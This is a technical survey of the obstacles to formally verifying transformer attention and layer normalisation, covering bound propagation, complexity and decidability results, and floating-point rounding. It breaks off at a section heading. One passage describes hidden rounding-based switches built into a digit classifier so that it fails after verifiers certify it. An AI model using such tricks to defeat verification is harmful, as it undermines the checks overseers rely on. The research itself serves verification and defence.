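# Obstacles to formally verifying attention and layer normalisation in transformers

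## What a transformer layer computes and what a verifier must prove

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish this, because it covers only the inputs tried. Most verification methods were developed for networks that alternate linear maps with very simple nonlinear units, and they work well on small networks of this kind. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain attention, which lets each position in a text draw on other positions, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between steps. Both have proved difficult to verify. In the May 2026 preprint *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao judge that transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

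### The layer, step by step

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the first layer receives these vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ entries. Every layer returns $n$ new vectors, also with $d$ entries each. The formulas below broadly follow the encoder layer in Bollig's (2026) lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*.

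An attention head starts by multiplying each vector by three matrices, which training has fixed:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

These are the query, key and value of position $i$. The match between a query and a key determines how strongly one position draws on another, and the value is the content it draws. The head measures the match with a score, the scaled product of the two vectors:

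$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores of position $i$ into attention weights,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_{im}}},$$

which are positive and add up to one. Two scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output of the head at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. In models that generate text from left to right, both sums run only over positions up to $i$, so that no position can draw on later ones.

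A layer usually has several heads. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix, which gives a vector $u_i$ of the original width $d$. The rest of the layer is

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + u_i), \qquad x'_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\hat{x}_i + F(\hat{x}_i)\big), \qquad F(z) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The additions $x_i + u_i$ and $\hat{x}_i + F(\hat{x}_i)$ are residual connections: the layer adds its result to what came in instead of replacing it. $F$ is the feed-forward block, an ordinary two-layer network that acts on each position separately. Its nonlinear unit, the ReLU, is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. (Many recent models use smooth units in its place.)

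LN stands for layer normalisation. For a vector $z$ whose $d$ entries have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its entry number $c$ is

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)_c = \gamma_c \, \frac{z_c - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}} + \beta_c ,$$

with learned constants $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ and a small positive $\eta$ that prevents division by zero. Normalisation discards the overall level and scale of a vector. Leaving aside the constants, it sends (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to the same place, roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Many later models apply it before the attention and feed-forward steps and not after them, which changes the order of the operations but not their kind.

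### Specifications, certificates and the gap

A verifier needs a specification, which is the exact property to prove together with its input set, the collection of inputs for which the property must hold. Robustness is the specification that researchers have studied most for transformers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, take a sentence that a two-class sentiment classifier labels correctly, choose some of its word positions, and let the embedding at each chosen position move anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of its original value. Call this input set $S$. If $y_c$ is the model's score for the correct class and $y_{c'}$ its score for the other, the quantity of interest is the worst-case margin

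$$\delta = \min_{X \in S} \big( y_c(X) - y_{c'}(X) \big).$$

The classification is unchanged throughout $S$ exactly when $\delta$ is positive.

Computing $\delta$ exactly usually takes too much computation, so a verifier computes a number $\delta^L$ that is provably no greater than $\delta$. If $\delta^L$ is positive, it is a certificate that the specification holds for the whole input set. The difference $\delta - \delta^L$ is called the gap. Suppose the true margin $\delta$ is 0.4 and the verifier computes $\delta^L = -0.3$, a gap of 0.7. The model is robust on this input set, but the verifier cannot prove it because the lower bound is negative.

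A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a real counterexample. Methods that rest on $\delta^L$ are sound but incomplete. They typically obtain the bound by relaxation, which replaces each difficult function with simpler constraints that allow all of its behaviour and some behaviour it cannot produce. A property that holds for this enlarged set also holds for the original, but a violation in the enlarged set may be one of the impossible behaviours. Liu and colleagues call such a violation a false alarm.

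A second specification replaces the ball of radius $\epsilon$ with word substitutions. Each position has a list of admissible synonyms, and the classification must stay the same for every combination. The input set is finite but can be very large. A twenty-word sentence with five options per position has $5^{20}$ variants, about 95 trillion. Liu and colleagues motivate their work partly by attacks of this kind, although they certify a region around the embeddings. Certifying a ball that contains the embeddings of all the listed synonyms also covers the substitutions. But the ball contains many vectors that belong to no word, and a verifier can fail because of them even when no actual rewording changes the answer.

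A third example concerns explanations of a model. Interpretability researchers sometimes isolate a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out one task, and describe it with a short symbolic program. The specification is that circuit $C$ and program $P$ choose the same output on every input in a set $R$:

$$\text{for all } x \in R: \quad \arg\max C(x) = \arg\max P(x).$$

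This has the same form as the equivalence property that Bollig formulates for two networks, whose practical use is to replace a large network with a smaller one that gives the same answers on $R$. Here, too, the strength of the property depends largely on $R$. Agreement on a list of a thousand prompts, for example, is much weaker than agreement on all prompts up to a given length.

A proved property is only as useful as its specification. The definition of robustness that Liu and colleagues use requires the transformer to keep the label it originally assigned, so a model that misclassifies a film review satisfies the specification if it gives the same wrong label under every small perturbation. Bollig points out that somebody who could write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a dog would probably not need a neural network to classify them. People can write down partial properties such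 as robustness, or fairness in the sense that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive attributes get the same decision. Bollig lists what a useful specification for transformers would be as an open problem. Broad aims such as honesty have no accepted formal specification, and better solvers would not provide one. A specification of honesty would have to relate a model's statements to the facts, and perhaps to whatever the model internally represents as fact.

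### Bounding and splitting on a two-unit network

Verifiers have two basic tools, and a network small enough to check by hand shows both. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 .$$

The specification is that $y \le 0.6$ for every $x$ in the range. It is true, because $y$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$.

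The first tool is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges operation by operation. In its simplest form the ranges are intervals. Since $x$ lies in [−1, 1], $h_1$ lies in [0, 1]. Since $2x - 1$ lies in [−3, 1], $h_2$ also lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the two intervals puts $y$ in [−1, 1]. The upper bound of 1 is correct but too weak to prove the specification, with a gap of 0.5. No input reaches this bound, because $h_1 = 1$ needs $x = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ needs $x \le 0.5$. The bound is loose because intervals do not record that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same input.

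Linear bounds keep part of that information. CROWN, a widely used family of bound propagation methods, encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions of its input. On [−1, 1] the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its end points, so $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$. For a lower bound on $h_2$, any line through the kink with a slope between 0 and 1 will do, and slope ¼ gives $h_2 \ge (2x-1)/4$. Subtraction yields

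$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{2x-1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

The terms in $x$ cancel and the gap shrinks to 0.25. No other slope does better, so the specification still lacks a proof.

The second tool is splitting. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative, and it is linear within each of these two phases. The verifier can split the input range at $x = 0.5$, where the second unit changes phase. For $x \le 0.5$ that unit is inactive, so $y = h_1 \le 0.5$. For $x \ge 0.5$ both units are active, so $y = x - (2x - 1) = 1 - x \le 0.5$. Both cases satisfy the specification, which completes the proof.

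Two units have four combinations of phases, but the first unit can't be inactive while the second is active, because that would require $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.5$ at once. One split was enough here because the restriction it imposed settled the rest. The general procedure, branch and bound, computes a bound, stops if it suffices, and otherwise splits the input set or the range of some operation and bounds each piece separately. The procedure is complete on ReLU networks because once every unit has a definite phase, the remaining problem has only linear constraints, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.

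### Why ReLU networks suit solvers, and why they remain hard

A function is piecewise linear if its domain can be divided into finitely many regions, on each of which the function is linear plus a constant. The ReLU has two such regions, and any network of linear maps and ReLUs is also piecewise linear. Such networks are therefore natural inputs for two mature kinds of software.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. The user encodes the network, the input set and the negation of the property as constraints. Any solution is then a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property is proved. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ is encoded as two linear cases: either $z \le 0$ and $h = 0$, or $z > 0$ and $h = z$.

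The other is the mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding of this sort, with a switch $b$ that is 0 for an active unit and 1 for an inactive one:

$$h - s = z, \qquad 0 \le h \le M^{+}(1-b), \qquad 0 \le s \le M^{-} b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $b = 0$ forces the auxiliary variable $s$ to zero, so $h = z$, and setting $b = 1$ forces $h$ to zero. The constants must satisfy $-M^{-} \le z \le M^{+}$ for every input in the set. Bound propagation can supply them. In the example above, the second unit has $M^{+} = 1$ and $M^{-} = 3$. If the input set is unbounded, such constants may not exist.

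A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of phases, and a general-purpose SMT solver may end up working through all of them (Albarghouthi, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was an early and influential attempt to avoid this. It extstends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly. The algorithm keeps a tentative value for every variable, lets some ReLU relations be temporarily wrong, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two phases only after repeated repairs of that unit (five, in the paper's implementation). *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) later described Reluplex as an instance of branch and bound, in which each split creates one subproblem per phase.

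Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries. The optimisation solver Gurobi solved three, two of the four general SMT solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. Real safety properties took longer. One bounds the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the remaining four. The proofs took about 110 hours of computation and over 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ conceivable cases. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting about a tenth of the units fixed the phase of all the others, as in the two-unit example on a smaller scale. Their program used floating-point arithmetic,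 and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

There is a theoretical reason to expect no method that is fast on every ReLU network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some input in a set leads to an output in another set is NP-complete. A problem in the class NP is one where a proposed solution is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of them in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The argument turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates a clause:

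$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3),$$

which is 0 if all three values are 0 and 1 otherwise. Add up the results for $k$ clauses, and the output can reach $k$ exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. A fast verifier would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

However, a network's inputs are real numbers, and the construction needs them to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in how the original proof handled this and in its argument that the problem is in NP. For that argument, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of every ReLU, which leaves only a linear problem. They accepted the original conclusion and strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer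 and a single output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty lies in choosing the phases. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complement of deciding whether one does, so Bollig classes it as coNP-complete. These results concern the worst case, and the aircraft networks show that particular instances can be manageable.

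### Operations that are not piecewise linear

Most of the methods above assume that, after enough splitting, only linear pieces are left. The following table examines the transformer layer against that assumption.

| Step | Operation on quantities that vary with the input | Piecewise linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | Multiplication by fixed matrices | Yes |
| Scores | Products of query entries and key entries | No |
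| Softmax | Exponentials, a sum, a division | No |
| Weighted sum | Products of attention weights and value entries | No |
| Residual connections | Addition | Yes |
| Feed-forward block | Fixed matrices and ReLUs | Yes |
| Layer normalisation | Squares, a square root, a division | No |

The products in the second and fourth rows differ from ordinary matrix multiplication because both factors change with the input. If the query and key matrices simply copied their input, a token's score with itself would be the squared length of its vector, up to scaling, and no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce a square exactly. Shi and colleagues call this "cross-nonlinearity" and note that feed-forward networks have nothing like it. They also note that attention's output at one position depends on the inputs at all the others, so a verifier that traces bounds back to the input must track many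 more dependencies.

Splitting still helps with such operations, because a relaxation fits more tightly over a smaller range, and a property that holds by a margin may be provable after enough splits. But each piece of a curve is still curved, so splitting need not end in a finite list of linear cases, and the completeness argument for ReLU networks does not carry over.

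## Exponentials, square roots and rounding errors

A complete method for transformers could still exist if some algorithm other than splitting could decide constraints with products, square roots and exponentials directly. Logicians have studied whether such an algorithm exists, and their answer for layer normalisation differs from their answer for the softmax.

### What an algorithm can decide over the real numbers

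ReLU networks need only linear real arithmetic, whose formulas combine sums, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", but never multiply two variables. Bollig bases a specification language for networks on this arithmetic and proves it decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given formula is true. The proof represents real numbers as infinite sequences of symbols and uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read such sequences.

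Products of variables increase the computation needed, but the problem remains decidable. Alfred Tarski's decision method, published in 1948, can settle any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, with connectives and quantifiers. General methods like this can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. A search for a counterexample needs only "there exists", but the known algorithms for this case still take exponential time in the worst case. A transformer layer that receives 32 tokens with 64 entries each already has 2,048 input variables.

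Layer normalisation fits into Tarski's framework. For an input $z$ with $d$ entries, introduce extra variables $m$, $v$, $t$ and $y_c$ and require

$$d\,m = \sum_c z_c, \qquad d\,v = \sum_c (z_c - m)^2, \qquad t^2 = v + \eta, \qquad t \ge 0, \qquad t\,y_c = z_c - m .$$

The condition $t \ge 0$ selects the positive square root. Since $\eta$ is positive, $t$ cannot be zero, so the last equation can replace the division. All the constraints are polynomial, so in principle neither the square root nor the division is an obstacle.

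The same trick removes the division from the softmax. If $u_j$ stands for $e^{s_j}$, the attention weight $a_j$ satisfies the polynomial equation $a_j \sum_m u_m = u_j$. The constraint $u_j = e^{s_j}$ remains, and no finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities can express it, even over a short interval.

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Tarski's result extends to statements with the exponential function if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this unproved conjecture from number theory is that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations except those that follow from rules such as $e^{x+y} = e^x e^y$. The conjecture matters when an expression with exponentials might equal exactly zero. Calculating enough digits will reveal the sign of any nonzero value, but no number of digits can confirm that a value is zero.

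Suppose each input to the verification problem ranges over a closed interval. If the worst-case margin $\delta$ is positive, sufficiently fine splitting with guaranteed bounds will eventually prove the specification. If $\delta$ is negative, a sufficiently fine search will find a counterexample. The procedure might run forever only if $\delta$ is exactly zero. The open conjecture is therefore a small problem in practice compared with the number of pieces the splitting may need.

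Delta-complete solvers deliberately do not decide borderline cases exactly. The best known is dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke presented in 2013. The user chooses a tolerance $\tau$ (the "delta" of the name) and a bounded range for every variable. The solver then returns one of two results: either the constraints have no solution, or they have one after each constraint is loosened by $\tau$. If the constraints describe a counterexample, the first result proves that none exists, but the second may be a false alarm. For example, with a tolerance of 0.001 and a true margin of 0.0004, dReal may return a loosened counterexample although the model is robust. A smaller tolerance would settle this case but would usually require more splitting.

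### Inputs of any length

So far the number of inputs has been fixed, but a transformer can read sequences of any length. This creates a separate obstacle that does not depend on the exponential. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one input sequence. Many specifications reduce to this question. For example, to prove that a model accepts only sequences in which every key is followed by a value, a verifier must show that no accepted sequence breaks the rule.

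Their main result concerns a class of encoders, which are transformers that read a whole sequence and output a single classification. Each position's vector contains its number $i$ and the running sum $1 + 2 + \dots + i$. Each attention score is the product of a query and a key, passed through a small ReLU network. The hardmax replaces the softmax, giving all the attention to the highest score and sharing it equally among ties. ReLU networks do the remaining computation, and the construction contains no layer normalisation. The question is undecidable for this class, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer in it.

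The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a transformer. Each puzzle has a finite set of tile types, rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and a prescribed first and last tile. Solving it means deciding whether any triangle of tiles, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, meets these conditions. No algorithm solves all such puzzles. Sälzer and colleagues write a triangle as a sequence, row by row, and build a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the valid ones. Two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position. In the third layer, separate heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the neighbour in the following row, and ReLU networks check the rules. The fourth layer collects the results. An algorithm that could tell whether such a transformer accepts any input would also solve the puzzle.

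Sälzer and colleagues then restrict the arithmetic or the input length:

| Attention and position vectors | Arithmetic | Input length | Does the model accept some input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, with position number and running sum | Exact | Any | Undecidable |
| Hardmax, with position number and running sum | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Any | Undecidable |
| Any computable class that includes the hardmax class above | Any that the class allows | At most $N$ | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
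| Softmax or hardmax, with position vectors that repeat periodically | Fixed number of bits | Any | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or hardmax, with arbitrary position vectors | Fixed number of bits | Any | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that a proposed solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The case with a length limit has two results because complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description, which depends on how the limit is written. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols as a row of strokes, which gives the NP result, but only 10 in binary, which gives the NEXPTIME result.

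With a fixed number of bits, the model can distinguish only finitely many situations. Sälzer and colleagues show that in the periodic case, a very long accepted sequence contains stretches that can be removed and the model will still accept it. So if the model accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and an algorithm only has to check sequences up to that length. Their undecidability and hardness proofs rely on the hardmax, and they leave open whether the results also hold for the softmax.

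Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin study a different model in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (ICLR 2026). Their transformers use unique-hard attention, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule selects the leftmost or rightmost in a tie. A mask can restrict a head to earlier or later positions. The model has ReLU layers and rational weights, but no position vectors or layer normalisation. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is just as hard. Under standard assumptions, both problems take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

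The draft course chapter *Transformers* (2024) explains why such models are decidable. Each vector depends on at most two vectors from the layer below, so without position vectors an alphabet of $k$ symbols can produce at most $(k+1)^{2^\ell} - 1$ different vectors after $\ell$ layers, however long the input is. For two symbols the limit is 8 after one layer, 80 after two and about 43 million after four.

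The hardness arises because a small transformer can be built to accept only very long sequences. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe one that accepts only sequences of 16 blocks, numbered in order in binary from 0000 to 1111. At the end of each block, a head finds the end of the previous block, and the model checks that the number has increased by one. By arranging such counters in rows and columns, they obtain transformers whose shortest accepted sequence has a length doubly exponential in the size of the model. The exponential limit of Sälzer and colleagues does not apply because their encoders have no masks or tie-breaking rules that would let a position find the nearest earlier position of a given kind.

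### What these results imply for one model

An undecidability result rules out a single algorithm that is sound, complete and automatic for every model in a class and for inputs of every length, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular model. A deployed language model has fixed weights, a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has finitely many inputs, and a computer could in principle run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sequences of 1,000 tokens, that would take about $10^{4699}$ runs. The obstacle for a bounded context is therefore the amount of computation. The hardness results make it unlikely that any method can keep the computation manageable for every model, and even a single attention head is NP-hard to analyse in general. As with ReLU networks, though, these results concern only the worst case.

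Sälzer and colleagues note that the complexity bounds do not directly apply to the existing verifiers for transformers, because these are all incomplete. The theorems also do not cover robustness in a ball around an embedding, where the input is a set of real vectors of fixed length.

Some properties can be proved even when the general verification problem is undecidable. C-RASP is a small programming language that counts how often conditions hold in a sequence, and researchers have linked it closely to several variants of softmax transformers. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) report that no algorithm can decide in general whether a C-RASP program recognises a trivial language, such as the empty one. They nevertheless prove properties of C-RASP programs for sequences of every length by translating the programs into Lustre, a language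 for embedded systems, and running an existing checker, Kind 2. In one experiment, they searched for small programs equivalent to given ones and accepted a candidate only after Kind 2 had proved the equivalence. This succeeded within 300 seconds for 15 of 18 benchmark languages, though the programs were short and were not trained transformers.

### Floating-point addition depends on its order

The theorems about real numbers describe a model that computes exactly. Deployed models use floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, and round after almost every operation. As a result, addition is no longer associative. For example, a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits computes $(1000 + 4) + 4$ as 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 after each addition. It computes $1000 + (4 + 4)$ as 1010, because the exact sum, 1008, rounds up.

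Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers behave the same way at a larger scale. They cannot represent $2^{53} + 1$, so evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, this happens at $2^{24}$, about 17 million.

A transformer sums long lists of numbers when it computes the product of a query and a key, the denominator of the softmax, the weighted sum of the values, and the mean and variance in layer normalisation. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. Because rounding errors depend on this order, one set of weights defines a family of slightly different functions. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that their complexity theorems carry over to fixed-precision arithmetic, but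 for floating point only if the order of evaluation is fixed.

### How rounding has broken proofs

Early attacks exploited numerical errors in verification. In 2021 Jia and Rinard found inputs that networks misclassified when run, even though the inputs lay inside regions where a complete verifier had certified the networks as robust. That year Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors in the optimisation solver a verifier relied on.

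A careful verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval is certain to contain the exact real value. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, an ICML paper, proved that it need not contain the value that the deployed network computes. One of their constructions is the sum

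$$\underbrace{1 + 1 + \dots + 1}_{512 \text{ times}} + 2^{53} - 2^{53} .$$

No step needs rounding in the order written, so interval arithmetic returns the single value 512, the exact answer. However, a machine that starts with $2^{53}$ rounds away each 1 it adds and ends with 0. The verifier's interval is correct for the mathematical sum but does not contain that machine's result.

Szász and colleagues used such sums to build hidden switches, which they inserted into a classifier for handwritten digits with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units. The altered network normally classified 98.11% of test images correctly, but only 0.11% once a switch was triggered. The precision of the arithmetic triggers one type of switch, and the order of addition triggers three others. In one case, the network worked normally on a graphics processor when given ten images at a time but failed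 when given one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including several from the CROWN family, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch, which uses the sum above. All ten detected the easiest order switch. Four detected the intermediate one, which the researchers attribute to luck because none of these methods guarantees detection.

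The networks were sabotaged and none was a transformer, so the experiment does not measure how often an ordinary trained model violates its certificate. The hardest switch also never fired in the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a sound verifier must detect it anyway, because nobody can easily list every order of addition a complex system might use. This seems right for protection against an attacker who knows the deployment. For an honestly trained model with a comfortable margin, rounding is a less urgent worry than the gap in the bounds.

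Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard, and they show that obvious candidates, such as adding the numbers in decreasing order, do not always give the minimum. Numerical analysis offers a bound that is easier to compute but looser. For a known precision, and as long as no number overflows, the rounding error of a sum of $n$ terms is at most about $(n-1)\,u$ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. Here $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, $2^{-53}$ for 64-bit numbers. For the sum above, this allows an error of about 1,026. The resulting interval, roughly −514 to 1,538, contains 0 but is very wide for a sum whose exact value is 512.

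### Verifying the program instead of the formula

Another approach is to verify the code that runs. General software verifiers can reason about floating-point operations bit by bit, and engineers already use them on industrial programs. The preprint *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 small C programs for which the right answers were known in advance. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

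Rounding can make even tiny programs violate properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The activation function $x/(1+|x|)$ mathematically never decreases as $x$ grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.9374999 at $x = 15.0000029$.

The benchmark includes 14 properties of softmax code and 12 of layer-normalisation code, including linear bounds on the softmax, monotonicity, and whether the output has the correct norm. The vectors have between 2 and 10 entries, whereas a transformer typically normalises vectors with hundreds or thousands. Across the whole benchmark, the verifiers on average gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They gave no verdict on most programs. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools cannot reliably check more than a single layer at a time.

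The C standard library leaves the exact result of its exponential function to each implementation, so the same softmax code can give different results with different libraries. MUSL, one of the two libraries that Manino and colleagues studied, guarantees correct rounding for its 32-bit square root but not for its other functions. The other library, CORE-MATH, provides correctly rounded functions with formally verified algorithms, but no square root. Giving the verifiers explicit code for the functions made little difference to the results.

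### Round-off error and depth

If software verification does not scale, a verifier could still prove that a property holds for the real-valued model with some margin. If that margin is larger than the worst possible round-off error, the property also holds for the deployed model. The margin needed depends on how rounding errors grow through the layers.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, derive such a bound for transformers that generate text from left to right, with one attention head per layer and the same precision throughout. The work is a preprint. Their bound on the relative error of each output entry grows exponentially with the number of layers $L$. When all layers are identical, it grows like

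$$\left(1 + 4\sqrt{d}\;\sigma_{\max}\big(|W_K|^\top |W_Q|\big)\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W_K^\top W_Q)}{\sigma_{\min}(W_K^\top W_Q)}\right)^{L} .$$

$|W|$ is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest factors by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Query and key matrices that stretch some directions far more than others therefore make the bound worse. Even in a mild case, with $d = 20$ and query and key matrices that leave every vector unchanged, the expression in brackets is about 19. Over ten layers, the bound grows by a factor of almost six trillion. A single rounding in 32-bit arithmetic has a relative error of up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the guarantee would be useless at that depth.

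Budzinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that they generously overestimate the base of this exponential. They also ran 5,000 simulations of a 40-layer transformer with random weights, 20 tokens and vectors of 20 entries. The mean relative error did grow almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower, so large errors were rare. This is reassuring for everyday use but less useful for verification, because a certificate has to cover the rare cases too, and random weights may behave differently from trained ones.

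Layer normalisation can turn a tiny rounding error into a large relative one when it subtracts the mean from an entry close to it. If the entry is 100.01 and the mean is 100.00, a rounding error of 0.01 in either number is a relative error of only 0.01%, but it can wipe out the difference or double it. Root-mean-square normalisation, which the LLaMA models use, rescales the vector without subtracting the mean, and Budzinskiy and colleagues find it more stable. They also recommend computing the scores and the softmax in higher precision.

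### Exact arithmetic and proof assistants

A verifier for small transformer circuits can avoid rounding errors by using exact rational arithmetic. Every finite floating-point weight is a fraction, and sums, products, divisions and ReLUs of fractions are also fractions. The exponential and the square root usually give irrational results, so the verifier must replace these functions or enclose their results in rational bounds. Because the fractions tend to get longer with every multiplication, outward rounding is much faster. It gives slightly wider bounds, but a proof about the real-valued model is just as sound. Neither method establishes what the deployed program computes. Szász and colleagues stress that a proof in full precision applies to a deployed network only if the network itself runs in full precision.

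Proof assistants such as Lean deal with a different risk, mistakes in the verifier's own code or mathematics. A small trusted program checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If somebody proves in Lean that a bounding method is sound, users no longer have to trust the original pencil-and-paper argument, although the proof does not make loose bounds tighter. Users still have to trust that the definitions in Lean match the model. If those definitions use real numbers, the theorem applies only to real-number arithmetic. To cover floating point, they must also state the precision, the order of operations and the exponential function that the deployed program uses.

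Making verification sound for deployed networks probably requires changes to how they are deployed. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. For instance, if the order of operations is fixed and known, bound propagation can follow the same order with the same precision and rounding rules, so its bounds hold for the deployed network. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and bounds the rounding error. Both options restrict how engineers can run a model, and high-speed parallel hardware often does not add numbers in a fixed order.

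## Products of queries and keys

If rounding is ignored, the score is the first step of the layer that linear bounds cannot represent exactly, because it multiplies the query by the key and both depend on the input.

### Two factors that both vary

Written in terms of the token vectors, a score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

A function of this kind is bilinear: it is linear in $x_i$ while $x_j$ stays fixed, and linear in $x_j$ while $x_i$ stays fixed, but not linear in the two together. If the tokens move from their original vectors $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_j$ by $u_i$ and $u_j$, the score becomes

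$$s_{ij} = \bar{x}_i^\top M \bar{x}_j + u_i^\top M \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top M u_j + u_i^\top M u_j .$$

Suppose the query and key tokens have one entry each, at 3 and 2, and $M = 1$. If they are perturbed by $u_i$ and $u_j$, the score is $6 + 2u_i + 3u_j + u_i u_j$, and only the last term is a product of two unknowns. Perturbations of up to 0.1 change the linear part by at most 0.5 and the product by at most 0.01. For perturbations of up to 1, these bounds are 5 and 1. The product therefore matters little for small input sets and much more for larger ones. If the query token is fixed, $u_i$ is zero and the score is a linear function of the key token.

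The same problem arises in the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, which multiplies attention weights by values. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) bound each product of two numbers separately in both steps. A head that reads 20 tokens, with 64 entries in each query, key and value, computes 25,600 products for its scores and another 25,600 for its outputs.

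### The McCormick planes

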